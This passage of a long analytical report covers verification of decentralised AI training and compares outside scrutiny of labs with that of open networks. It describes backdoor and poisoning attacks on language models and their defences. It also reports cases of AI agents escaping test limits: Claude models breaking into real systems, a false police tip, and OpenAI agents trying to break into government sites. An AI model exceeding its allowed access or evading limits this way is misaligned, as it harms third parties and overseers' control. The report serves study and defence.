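| Which data they used | The network assigned certain data | Whether the contributor trained on those data and nothing else |
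| How the model behaves | At most, test results that somebody posted | Whether the results are right, and everything the tests missed |

A contributor's claim to have used the assigned data is easier to check in some kinds of training than in others. In INTELLECT-2's reinforcement learning, outside workers wrote answers to mathematics and coding problems. *INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a fixed formula that used each worker's address, the training step and the number of answers the worker had already submitted to choose its problems. Workers couldn't pick easy problems, and a validator could rerun the formula to check whether they had answered the assigned ones. In pretraining, a system like Gauntlet has to infer from an update's effects whether the contributor used the assigned text.

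Lidin and colleagues kept Covenant-72B's updates in cloud storage, partly so that the validator could examine them without anyone writing them to the blockchain. If somebody saved all the selected updates, an outsider could apply them in order and check whether they produce the published model. At 2 gigabytes each, with an average of 16.9 updates per round over 6,190 rounds, the files would take up about 210 terabytes, which is a lot to store but would cost far less than a new training run. A match would show only that nobody had tampered with the weights between rounds.

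### Four ways to check the computation

A checker can repeat the work, make contributors risk a deposit, demand a mathematical proof, or rely on special hardware. *Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) gives costs for repetition and proofs. Its authors, most of whom work at Gensyn, a company that develops decentralised training, favour an improved form of repetition.

| Method | Extra cost | What it assumes | State |
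|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating the work | At least as much again, or less for random samples | Honest machines get matching results, and at least one machine is honest | Demonstrated on small models; in use for generated text |
| Forfeitable deposits | The cost of the checks, plus money that contributors can't use elsewhere | Somebody really checks, and cheats care about the money | In use |
| Cryptographic proofs | At least 10,000 times the original computation | The mathematics and software are sound | Practical only for very small models in early 2025 |
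| Trusted hardware | Fairly small, because the chip does the work once | The manufacturer is honest and nobody has tampered with the chip | On sale |

Cryptographic proof is in principle the most attractive method of verification, because the checker needn't trust anyone or redo the work. But for a model with 125 million weights, producing a proof took over a minute for one prediction pass and about 15 minutes for one training step. If proving takes 10,000 times as much computation as the original work, proving all of Covenant-72B's training would take about 5 × 10²⁷ operations, more than Epoch AI expected from a network with as much investment as Bitcoin.

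Trusted hardware avoids this overhead. A secure chip runs a program in an area the chip's owner can't look into, then signs a statement of which program it ran, using a key built in by the manufacturer. Nvidia sells data-centre chips with this feature. Trusted hardware suits a cloud company with guarded buildings better than an open network, where a dishonest contributor can take the chip to a laboratory and try to extract the key. It also makes every contributor depend on the manufacturer, although the network is supposed to need no central authority.

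### Why honest machines disagree

Two machines that repeat the same work often get slightly different results, even when nobody cheats. Computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with 100 + 0.4, it rounds 100.4 to 100, then adds the other 0.4 and rounds to 100 again. If it starts with 0.4 + 0.4, it gets 0.8, then adds 100 and rounds 100.8 to 101.

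Real chips keep more digits, but training involves an enormous number of additions, and chips vary in how they divide them up. Small differences carry over from one step to the next, and even a tiny one gives the two results completely different hashes. A checker who requires an exact match will therefore accuse honest contributors, but allowing small differences lets contributors cheat within that margin.

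Arun and colleagues get rid of the differences. Their software library, RepOps, makes every chip do the sums in the same order wherever the order affects the result. Any remaining disagreement then means that somebody made a mistake or cheated, and Verde lets a referee with little computing power find out who. Suppose two contributors each train the same model for 10,000 steps and report different results:

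1. Each contributor sends the referee hashes of 20 evenly spaced versions of the model. The referee finds the first pair that differs, which narrows the dispute to 500 steps.
2. The contributors rerun those 500 steps and save more versions. The referee narrows the dispute to 25 steps, and then in the same way to a single step.
3. The contributors send hashes for every operation within that step, and the referee finds the first operation on which they disagree.
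4. If they agree on what went into the operation but not on what came out, the referee does that one operation itself and sees who was wrong.

The contributors rerun only about 5% of the training, and the referee needs roughly a hundredth of the computing resources used to run the model. The referee will reach the right result if at least one contributor is honest, but it can accept a false result if all of them are dishonest.

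The fixed order slows the chips down. Training a model with 1 billion weights took 67% longer on one type of data-centre chip and nearly five times as long on a smaller one. On the larger chip, doing all the work twice would take about 2 × 1.67 = 3.3 times as much chip time as ordinary training. Repeating only a random 5% would cut this to about 1.75 times. The figure couldn't go below 1.67, because contributors don't know which work the referee will pick and so have to use the slower arithmetic throughout. In February 2025, RepOps also worked only on a single chip at 32-bit precision. Covenant-72B's contributors each needed at least eight chips, so they could not have used it in that form.

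Prime Intellect chose to tolerate the differences instead. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) checks text that a model has generated, not training updates. While generating text, the model produces a long list of internal numbers for each token, and rounding affects the largest numbers least. Every 32 tokens, the worker records the 128 largest, compressed to 258 bytes. A validator then runs the finished text through the same model and compares the numbers. The validator can process the whole text at once, so checking it can be up to 100 times faster than generating it.

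The validator rejects the text if more than 38 of the 128 numbers differ in their rough size, and it applies two further limits to the finer digits. In tests, when contributors ran the model honestly on different chips and software, at most 28 numbers differed in rough size. Secretly changing the model's instructions, for example to make it praise tacos, changed at least 67, and using a different model changed at least 125. TOPLOC therefore made no mistakes in these tests.

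Subtler changes are harder to catch, as Ong and colleagues acknowledge for small edits to the instructions and slight additional training of the model. This weakness matters more for sabotage than for ordinary cheating, because a worker who wants to save money usually has to make a big change, such as using a much smaller model, while a saboteur may need only a small one. TOPLOC also can't detect a worker who writes the text with a cheaper model and uses the required one only to produce the record, so INTELLECT-2 needed a separate statistical test for that.

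INTELLECT-2 also avoided part of the problem by limiting what strangers could do. Outside workers did about 4.5 times as much computation as the central training machines, but they only wrote answers. Trusted machines calculated all the changes to the weights, trusted validators checked the answers, and a central service handed out the tasks. Outsiders therefore still had to trust Prime Intellect for the training itself.

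### When a deposit deters cheating

INTELLECT-2's validators saved more time by checking only a random sample of submissions. If a file failed, the worker who submitted it forfeited stake and was removed from the run. Whether this deters cheating depends on the reward *r* for a piece of work, the cost *c* that a contributor saves by faking it, the stake *S*, and the probability *p* that a validator checks the work.

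An honest contributor earns *r* − *c*. A contributor who fakes the work has no costs. With probability 1 − *p* it escapes the check and collects *r*, and with probability *p* it loses *S*. On average, it earns (1 − *p*)*r* − *pS*. Honest work pays better when

*r* − *c* > (1 − *p*)*r* − *pS*,

which simplifies to

*p*(*r* + *S*) > *c*.

Suppose a piece of work pays $100 and costs $80 in computing, and validators check 5% of submissions. Then the stake *S* must satisfy 0.05 × (100 + *S*) > 80, so it has to exceed $1,500. If validators check only 1%, it has to exceed $7,900. Validators who never find anything may also stop checking, so Long suggests motivating them with occasional "jackpots".

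A saboteur also gains something from outside the network, worth *B*. It might be a rival company that profits if the model fails, or a government that wants a hidden fault in it. If the saboteur gets this benefit whether or not a validator later catches it, the stake deters it only when

*p*(*r* + *S*) > *c* + *B*.

If *B* is $1 million and the other numbers stay the same, the stake has to be about $20 million for a job that makes an honest contributor $20.

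No network could require a stake that large, because honest contributors would have to lock up the same amount and risk losing it to a false alarm. If a check wrongly fails one honest result in 1,000, a contributor with a $20 million stake loses an average of $1,000 for each piece of work. With a $1,500 stake, the average loss is about 8 cents.

The formula may be too pessimistic in one respect, because one bad submission will rarely corrupt a model. If the saboteur needs 50, and validators recognise every bad submission they check, the chance that all 50 escape detection is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. But a saboteur who can return under a new identity will need 13 attempts on average and lose 12 deposits worth $18,000 in total, which is still small compared with a gain of $1 million.

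Deposits therefore deter cheats much better than they deter determined enemies. Long sees some use in this, because outsiders willing to lose money could derail a run they thought dangerous. More elaborate payment rules are also weaker against enemies than against cheats. *VISTA* (2026) describes rules that keep training on course even when most workers are dishonest, but it assumes that those workers respond to rewards. Checking every submission before using it is a better defense against enemies. This is feasible for generated text, which is quick to check, but for training updates it would mean doing all the work at least twice.

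### Poisoned data and poisoned updates

A contributor can also harm the model while doing every calculation correctly. If someone has planted harmful material in the training text, a contributor who follows the rules exactly will train the model on that material and still pass a check of the computation.

A hostile contributor may not need much material to poison a model. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, an October 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, tested backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that appear only when the model's input contains a particular trigger. It found that as few as 250 malicious documents were enough to create one, whatever the size of the model.

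The team trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights. One hundred poisoned documents didn't reliably plant the behaviour, but 250 did, even though they made up only 0.00016% of the largest models' training text. Researchers had generally assumed that an attacker would need to control a certain percentage of the data, which would make large models harder to poison. The attack only made the models produce harmless gibberish. Anthropic cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or for more harmful behaviour, which earlier researchers had found harder to plant.

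Labs and open networks both face this risk because they train on text from the public web. In Covenant-72B's training data, 250 such documents would make up about one token in 2.6 million. Publishing the data gives outsiders a chance to find the documents, but they would have to know what to look for.

An open network's own contributors can also attack it. *Hail to the Thief* (Blagoev, Ersoy and Chen, 2025) studied decentralised reinforcement learning in which participants learn from one another's answers. When a quarter of the answers came from a hostile participant, the honest participants' models learned unwanted behaviour, which in one case appeared in nearly all their answers within 50 rounds. An automatic scoring rule can reward a correct answer without checking what else the answer contains.

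Blagoev and colleagues then tried two defences, which together stopped every attack except one that made answers needlessly long. But one of the defences, which used a separate model to judge each answer, rejected about a quarter of the good solutions in one test. Blagoev and colleagues also didn't test attackers who knew about the defences and adapted to them. They think exact reproducibility could be a perfect defence where all participants run the same model, because anyone could regenerate an answer and reject the original if the two differed. This would be a reason to accept the overhead of something like RepOps even in a network where lazy contributors weren't a concern.

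A hostile participant can tamper with a model even when holding only part of it. In *Backdoor Attacks on Decentralised Post-Training*, Ersoy, Blagoev and colleagues (2026) found that a participant who held one of four slices of a small model could plant a hidden behaviour, which still worked in 60% of cases after further safety training. A network that hides the full weights, as Long proposes, would also let fewer people search for such behaviour.

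The most encouraging results come from a setting with more trust. In *Backdoor Mitigation in Decentralized LLM Fine-Tuning*, Biswas, Garcia Bourrée and colleagues (2026) studied organisations, such as hospitals, that fine-tune a shared model without pooling their private data. Without a defence, a single attacker among 16 participants could make an honest participant's model refuse up to 78% of requests containing a trigger. When participants tested each other's updates and voted on which to reject, the attack's average success rate among the attacker's immediate neighbours fell from 48–63% to at most 2.2%, and they wrongly rejected no more than 4.7% of honest updates.

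But this works only if most of each participant's neighbours are honest. Hospitals that know one another can reasonably assume so. In a permissionless network, one attacker can register as many participants as it can afford, so whether the assumption holds depends on the price of stake and hardware.

All these experiments used fairly small models, and researchers played both attacker and defender. The experiments show that hidden sabotage is possible, but not that anyone has done it to a real network. The Christmas Day attack on Bittensor's training subnet was too crude to miss, but a successful backdoor would be designed to go unnoticed, so the lack of known cases is weak evidence that there are none.

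### What a lab has to protect

Closed labs don't accept updates from strangers, but they have secrets to keep. In one of two incidents that became public in October 2026, the authorities arrested an OpenAI engineer accused of hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested* (2026), OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had accessed its model weights. Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty.

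The other incident involved Cathedral, a cybersecurity start-up. *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that Cathedral's AI agents got in through third-party software in under 12 hours. Crónica Viva's *EEUU* (2026), drawing on the *Washington Post*, lists meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and internal messages among what they reached. Anthropic confirmed a limited intrusion but said the agents had not reached its source code, its model weights or users' conversations with Claude. It also said its own monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and accused the start-up of exaggerating the findings' importance for national security. Both companies have an interest in how serious the intrusion looks, since Cathedral works in security and Anthropic needs customers to trust it.

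No one has reported that either incident exposed model weights, so they are poor evidence that a lab can't protect its most valuable files. They do show that a lab has many routes to guard, including its own staff and the suppliers of its sales software.

Unlike a lab, which must guard secrets, an open network must protect its model from tampering. Covenant-72B's weights are public, so an intruder who copied them would gain nothing, but one who altered them unnoticed could harm everyone who used the model. Tampering is also easier to repair than theft, because a network that discovers a poisoned update can return to a version saved before it and train again, while a lab can't recover a stolen copy of its weights.

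An employee or intruder could also plant a fault in a closed model, so the contrast is only partial. A Protocol Model is the hardest to protect, because its full weights have to stay secret while strangers contribute work to it.

### Checking a closed lab without publishing its work

None of these checking methods requires an open network. While training a model, a lab could publish hashes of its data, its code and regular saved versions of the model, and keep the files themselves private. An auditor with confidential access could later rerun randomly chosen stretches of the training and check whether the results matched the saved versions. The public would learn whether the model came from the declared data without seeing that data, though they would have to trust the auditor instead of the lab.

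TOPLOC could also help detect whether a lab shows regulators one model and sells another. Ong and colleagues designed it to check companies that run open-weight models for customers and might secretly use a cheaper version or add their own instructions. An auditor with a copy of the model a government had tested could apply the same check to a lab's answers. It might also expose silently worsened answers like those Konwinski criticised at Anthropic, if the change was large enough to detect.

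Labs could have their own reasons to adopt such checks. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) proposes using them to detect theft of model weights. An intruder might smuggle weights out by hiding them in ordinary-looking answers, and a lab could look for answers its model would not have produced.

Facts about training are harder to prove without heavy computation. Arun and colleagues discuss two existing methods in which the developer shares saved versions of the model. A verifier either reruns the stretches of training where the weights changed most, or tests whether each version has memorized the text it was just trained on to an unusual degree. Both methods need far less computation than a cryptographic proof, but neither gives a firm guarantee, and researchers have found practical ways to fool such methods. Exact reruns would be more convincing, but RepOps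 was built for a single chip, and frontier training uses thousands at once.

Even a perfect check would cover only the training run the lab declared. It could show that a particular model came from particular data, but not that the lab had no other model. The lab would also need to publish the hashes during training, because waiting until the model was finished would give it time to invent records that fit.

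## What outside scrutiny has found in labs and in open projects

An outsider who knows exactly which data and code produced a model still does not know whether it is safe. Advocates of open networks expect openness to improve safety too, because more people can look for faults and press for repairs. Several recent cases allow a rough test of this claim, but they are a biased sample because they include only faults that someone found, and closed companies have more ways to hide theirs.

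The table compares five cases with fairly clear dates.

| Case | Who found the fault | How long it took | Access needed | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illegal images linked in LAION-5B, an open dataset | A Stanford researcher | 21 months from release | The public dataset and restricted databases of known images | LAION withdrew the dataset and published a cleaned one eight months later |
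| Backdoor in xz, an open-source tool | A Microsoft engineer, by luck | Five weeks from release | The public software | Linux distributions returned to older versions |
| Break-in by a Claude model during a test | Anthropic, while preparing files for an outside evaluator | About seven months | Private transcripts | Anthropic searched far more transcripts |
| False police tip from another Claude model | Anthropic | 72 days, and nine more until the police knew | Private transcripts | Anthropic cut live internet access for internal tests |
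| AI agents' attempt to break into a US Education Department site | Transluce, a research lab | 100 days until the department heard | Public web archives | The department learned of the attempt |

The open projects have no clear advantage in speed here, though five cases are far too few to compare averages. The access column is more informative.

### LAION-5B

LAION, a German non-profit, published LAION-5B in March 2022 for training image models. The dataset contained captions and web links for 5.85 billion images, but not the images themselves. In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory reported in *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models* that some of the links led to child sexual abuse material. He didn't need LAION's permission to examine the dataset, because anyone could download it.

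Finding the links was still hard. LAION eventually removed 2,236 of them, about one in 2.6 million, so someone who checked a million links at random would probably have found none. Thiel could narrow the search because LAION had published an estimate of how likely each image was to be unsafe. He then compared digital fingerprints of the suspect images with databases of known abuse images. Only a few organisations are allowed to hold such databases, and a Canadian child-protection centre helped confirm the matches. The discovery therefore depended on both open data and identifiable institutions with special authority.

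LAION took the dataset down when the findings came out. In August 2024, it released Re-LAION-5B, without the links that Thiel and several child-protection organisations had identified. Outsiders can check this correction by comparing the two lists. But LAION couldn't delete the copies that people had already downloaded, and removing a link doesn't change a model already trained on the image it points to. Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image model trained on part of the dataset, stayed on Hugging Face until the company Runway removed it, also in August.

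In *Multimodal datasets* (2021), Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe had already reported pornography and racist material in LAION's previous, smaller dataset. LAION then published one more than ten times as large. Public criticism may have encouraged it to add the safety scores, but it didn't have to fix the problem before releasing more data.

A closed company could have checked a private dataset against the same databases before training on it, and might have found the links sooner. But outsiders would have had to rely on the company's own account of the check.

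### Research that needs weights or training data

How much access researchers need depends on what they want to know. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with hidden security flaws. On a set of selected questions unrelated to code, the model then gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, for example saying that AI should enslave humans. The researchers used OpenAI's fine-tuning service for customers, without access to GPT-4o's weights, and repeated the experiment on open models.

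Other researchers had to look inside a model to explain the behaviour. Soligo, Turner and colleagues used an open-weight model from Alibaba for *Convergent Linear Representations of Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They recorded the model's internal numbers while it gave harmful and harmless answers, averaged each group, and subtracted one average from the other. When they removed the resulting pattern from the model's calculations, it gave far fewer harmful answers. Removing the same pattern also reduced harmful answers in versions that had learned the behaviour from different training data.

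OpenAI's researchers found related patterns inside GPT-4o that year, so a closed lab can do this research too. But only OpenAI can repeat the GPT-4o experiment, while anyone can repeat the one on the Alibaba model. In 2026, Ersoy and colleagues demonstrated an attack on decentralised training in which one participant planted a hidden behaviour through a single slice of the model. This also required weights that the researchers could change.

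Some research also needs the training data. *OLMoTrace* (Liu et al., 2025) describes a tool built at Ai2 that finds parts of an Olmo model's answer that appear word for word in its training data. If the model repeats a strange claim, a user may be able to find the document it came from. The tool can't explain an answer that copies nothing, and a match doesn't prove that the document caused the answer. Nobody outside OpenAI could build such a tool for GPT-4o, because its training data isn't public.

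These are good arguments for publishing weights and data, but not for permissionless training, because companies and institutes made all the models in question.

### What open-source software suggests

The xz backdoor of 2024 gives reason to doubt the assumption behind Nous Research's comparison with Linux, that people who can read code will find the faults in it. Many Linux systems use xz to compress files, and one overstretched volunteer ran the project. From late 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work to it and gradually became a maintainer. In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor that could have given the attacker control of many servers.

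Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, found it by accident five weeks later, while investigating why logging in to a test machine took about half a second longer than it should. Most Linux distributions had not yet put the new version of xz into their stable releases, and those that had distributed it quickly went back to an older one.

Openness let Freund trace the delay through the code and publish what he found without asking permission, but it had also helped the attacker get in. Although the community fixed the software, it has not held the attacker to account, because nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan is.

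A training network is exposed to the same strategy. A contributor could earn a good rating through months of useful updates before trying anything harmful. The slowdown that exposed the xz backdoor would probably be missing, too, because a backdoor in a model changes the values of existing weights instead of adding code, so the model needs no more calculation than before.

Jia Tan also kept part of the xz attack out of the public code repository. The instructions that activated it were only in the packaged release, which fewer people read. A network could similarly publish a model that differs from the one its records describe. Replaying all of Covenant-72B's saved updates, as outlined earlier, would expose such a substitution, but not a harmful update that the validator had accepted.

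AI has since made it much easier to read code. On 21 October 2026, the developers of PHP, a programming language that an estimated 70% of websites use, released emergency fixes for two critical flaws. Security researchers had found the flaws in audits using OpenAI and Google models, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). News of the flaws got out early, and TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026) reported that the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites for fear of attacks. Five days after the fixes, attackers had broken into a researcher's decoy servers, but SC Media UK had no reports of mass exploitation.

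But anyone could use the same AI model to examine the same code, so the defenders would have to move faster than the attackers until websites installed the fix. That would be harder for a training network, because fixing a fault in its model might require retraining, while the software's developers could correct a few lines and ask websites to update.

### What Anthropic found in its own records

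Some faults are visible only in a developer's private records. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes how a misconfiguration connected the models to the open internet, although they had been told they were in a simulation with no internet access.

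Anthropic had found the three cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts, which are records of what a model did and wrote. In August, while assembling files to share with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, Anthropic noticed some transcripts the scan had missed and found a fourth break-in, from January, in them. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts. It filtered them for signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that this picked out. The search found the four known cases and nothing else as serious.

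Outside scrutiny helped here before METR had investigated anything, because Anthropic discovered while preparing the files that its own search had been incomplete. But METR had this effect because it had negotiated access that a stranger could not have obtained. Anthropic agreed to an eight-week investigation, with a possible extension, in which METR could see a wide range of transcripts and speak to staff.

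The false police tip took less time to find but drew more criticism. On 18 July, Anthropic was testing Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page, from the Philadelphia police, was about an unsolved murder. Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that the instructions forbade creating accounts, entering personal data and submitting "anything destructive", but did not forbid submitting forms. Claude filled in the page's tip form, saying it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene.

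Anthropic found the tip on 28 September and told the police on 7 October. It had reviewed its cybersecurity tests first and lower-risk tests like this one last. The police called the delay of more than two months "unacceptable". To explain the last nine days, Anthropic says it told the police as soon as it completed its technical review, but Novaknown points out that the company had already shut the test down the day it found the tip. Anthropic could presumably have sent a short warning then and the details later.

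Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that the police were unaware of the tip until Anthropic contacted them, and then found it in their records, marked as spam. The tip carried no name or contact details, so even an officer who read it could not have known that an AI had written it.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company told the police, describes this and other cases. Claude models had exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted forms they shouldn't have, and worked around restrictions on access to data. The company said the real-world impact was minimal. The police tip does seem to have had little impact, in large part because of a spam filter in Philadelphia. Anthropic didn't name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid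 exposing weaknesses in their systems, so outsiders can't check most of its account. They could check the Philadelphia case because the police spoke publicly about it.

Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal tests, and that US officials said AI companies must notify the parties affected by such incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes another change, an automatic monitor that watches for a model trying to escape its test environment or unexpectedly getting online. The monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person.

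This is probably the best evidence in favour of identifiable developers. If somebody had run Covenant-72B as an agent and it had sent the same tip, the only record of its origin would have been on that person's machine, and nobody would have been searching millions of transcripts for it. Outsiders can study published weights to learn what a model might do, but they can't learn from them what other people's copies have done.

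### How outsiders traced OpenAI's agents

OpenAI had private records too, but outsiders found some of its agents' activity in records kept by others. urlquery.net is a security service that scans web addresses and publishes the results. *Early rogue AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) used these results to show that AI agents had been using the service to get around limits on their internet access since at least 6 March 2026. On three occasions in May and June, agents that had failed to get data by normal means tried to break into the sites that held it. One site belonged to an Australian government health agency. The agents' tasks had nothing to do with hacking, and the researchers saw no sign that the attempts succeeded.

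A week later, *AI Agents Targeted U.S. and Canadian Government Websites* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) added evidence from a Portuguese web archive. On 17 June, agents sent more than 200,000 requests to a US Department of Education site, including one crude, failed attempt to get past its normal limits. More than 10,000 requests carried a tag beginning with "oai". Almost all of those were for the figures needed to answer one question in DeepSearchQA, a public test of how well AI models find information. The researchers could therefore infer what the agents were trying to do without seeing their instructions.

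They were less confident about attributing similar activity on a Canadian government site to OpenAI. Public archives contain only what agents happened to send through them. Outsiders could report the activity, but they needed OpenAI to assess the damage, because its logs could show whose agents they were, what else the agents did and whether any attempt worked.

On 25 September, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had reached sites run by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Census Bureau. Who discovered this is disputed. Görgen (2026) writes in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that Transluce did, and that OpenAI hadn't noticed. NPR's *OpenAI says its models engaged with US government websites in misbehavior disclosure* (2026) reports OpenAI's account that it found the incidents in its continuing review. Both accounts could be partly true, since the reviewers may have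 used outside findings to decide where to look. The order of events is clearer in the Education Department's case, because Transluce itself warned the department, also on 25 September.

OpenAI said the agents had accessed only public information on the SEC sites. *OpenAI says its AI agents probed federal websites without the company's knowledge* (Elliott and Huo, 2026) reports that the agencies also said no private data had been exposed. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, conceded that the company had "not been as fast as we would have liked" in disclosing incidents (*OpenAI systems go rogue and meddle with US state sites*, The Irish Times, 2026).

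An Australian case is worse for OpenAI. Görgen, a critic of self-regulation, reports that the company learned in August of an intrusion into the website of Medicare, the country's public health system, but told the government only on 10 September, through a public mailbox, and then left the case off a published list of incidents. Private records are useful to the public only if the company acts on them, and if Görgen is right, OpenAI found a serious fault and still failed to report it promptly.

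According to Reuters' *Open AI's rogue agents used more sites than known* (2026), six independent investigations found that OpenAI's agents had used more than ten further websites for unauthorised communication, which in some respects resembled spam more than hacking.

Transluce's later *Incident Investigations* suggests how outside scrutiny might work for models that anyone can run. It includes October reports by volunteers about models from several other developers. In one case, agents seem to have been searching old newspapers, but the volunteers could not identify the model or who was running it. The activity was harmless, but if it had been dangerous, nobody would have known whom to contact.

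### Evaluators with special access

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, can test some models under conditions that ordinary users can't. It gave Claude Mythos 5 an exercise in which it had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. Anthropic's usual safeguards against hacking were off so the institute could see what the model could do, and internet access was deliberately enabled. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations.

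Nine in 43 is about 21%, but the rate should be much lower in ordinary use, where the safeguards are on and few people ask for a cyberattack. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) adds that nobody had told the models to stay off the internet, and that the institute wasn't sure when or to what extent the agent understood that its actions were real.

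Anthropic has some evidence on this last point from its own incidents. When it edited one transcript to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model acknowledged that real harm was more likely but continued the attack. Anthropic published the transcript so that others could build on the analysis, which suggests that a lab can publish particular evidence without releasing a model's weights.

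The institute disclosed the problem on 4 August and no longer leaves internet access on by default. Anthropic published its own assessment 80 days later, alongside an independent report from the institute. Both the evaluator and the developer had to explain themselves in public, and both changed their conduct. This is an unusually complete example of accountability, although the evaluator's test setup helped cause the harm.

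Transcripts may become less useful to such evaluators. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI researchers and outside experts had warned that the company's model Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. If a model writes down less of its reasoning, evaluators can still see what it did but have less evidence of why. With the weights, researchers could look for other evidence inside the model, as Soligo and colleagues did. This is a reason to give evaluators deeper access, which labs could provide confidentially.

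### What developers disclose

These incidents are weak evidence of how much developers normally reveal. The best-known attempt to measure this is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which researchers at Stanford and elsewhere compile. They score each company on 100 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether it discloses a model's size, the sources of its training data and how people use the model.

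The latest edition of the Foundation Model Transparency Index, from December 2025, covers 13 companies. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* states that seven of them submitted reports about their main models, and the Index team wrote the other six reports from what it could find. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) gives an average score of 40 out of 100, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest with 95, and xAI and Midjourney scored lowest with 14 each.

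The 2025 edition added harder questions about data acquisition, use and monitoring, and assessed Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time, so the fall doesn't mean that every company became 18 points more secretive. A fairer comparison would score the same companies on the same questions in both years. The low average is still worrying, and IBM raises it considerably. The other twelve companies average about 35.

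Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that the five developers that release their weights outscored the eight that don't, both overall and in every area. IBM's score of 95 skews this comparison. If IBM had scored 40, the average of the five would have been 11 points lower. Of the other four, AI21 Labs also did well, but Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta all finished in the bottom half. Stanford (2025) therefore warns against reading too much into the average, since a company can publish a model's weights and still reveal very little about its data, its risk assessments or how people use it.

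The Index measures whether companies disclose information, not whether the disclosures are accurate or lead to fixes. It assessed models such as OpenAI's o3 and Claude 4, so its scores don't reflect the incident reports of 2026.

Training data are among the things companies hide most, and none of the sixteen releases in Mozilla's comparison includes a data recipe. The Open Source Initiative's 2024 definition for AI requires one that describes the data well enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system. Mozilla prints the ten points of the older definition for software, which don't mention training data. A company can therefore follow familiar open-source habits and still leave out what Thiel needed to examine LAION-5B. Apertus and Olmo show that developers can do better, so Mozilla's finding applies to prominent releases rather than every open model.

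Regulators may be getting more information that the public doesn't see. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) reviewed 13 organisations and found uneven progress in public reporting, while voluntary commitments and recent laws increasingly favoured non-public disclosure. Such disclosure may be enough for an official to stop something dangerous, but other researchers can't use it to find problems the official missed.

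### Who would pay to examine a network's model

Anyone can download Covenant-72B and test it for backdoors or dangerous abilities without asking permission. The benchmark results described earlier don't rule these out, because a model with a hidden fault could score just as well.

Somebody has to pay for this work, though, and investigations can be expensive even for a company that already has the records. Linford (2026), in *OpenAI's cleanup signals a shift to outside oversight*, relays OpenAI's statement that reviewing its agents' unauthorised access was costing over $500,000 a day and covered 50 petabytes of data. Testing one downloadable model should cost far less. But while a lab has revenue and a reputation to protect, a network may have no safety budget and nobody responsible for commissioning tests.

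Government institutes are an alternative, but they have limited staff and good reason to concentrate on the most capable models. If Clark is right that Covenant-72B would have been impressive in 2023 or 2024, it should be a fairly low priority for them. A network's model would become a higher priority if it got close to the frontier, but by then it might already be public.

A network's token-holders would benefit collectively from knowing about its faults, but each has little reason to pay for an evaluation. Suppose an evaluation costs $100,000 and is worth $1,000 to each of 500 token-holders. It would be worth $500,000 to them together, but anyone who paid for it alone would lose $99,000. The network could solve this by reserving a share of new tokens for evaluations. Its members would then have to vote to fund tests that might lower the value of their tokens, and preferably let someone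 else choose the evaluator. Labs have a similar conflict of interest when they pick their own investigators.

Gauntlet's payment rules don't encourage contributors to look for backdoors, because they reward updates that improve the model's predictions. A contributor who spent a month looking for one would earn nothing from Gauntlet and might lose their place to someone who spent the month training the model.

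Tradable tokens create a financial incentive to expose faults, which a university project lacks. A trader who discovered a serious fault could borrow tokens, sell them, publish the evidence and buy the tokens back at a lower price. Investors who bet against companies sometimes expose fraud this way. Such traders would also have a reason to exaggerate, so other researchers would need to be able to repeat their tests, which public weights allow.

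A network could instead offer a bounty for finding faults, as software companies do. But the bounty would need to be large to attract skilled people, and a contributor could then plant a backdoor during training and collect the bounty by reporting it.

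## Misuse when no one controls access

A model can be dangerous even without a backdoor. Someone can ask a sound model to find a way into a hospital's computers, and whether anyone stops them depends largely on who runs the model.

### What a company can do, and what survives publication

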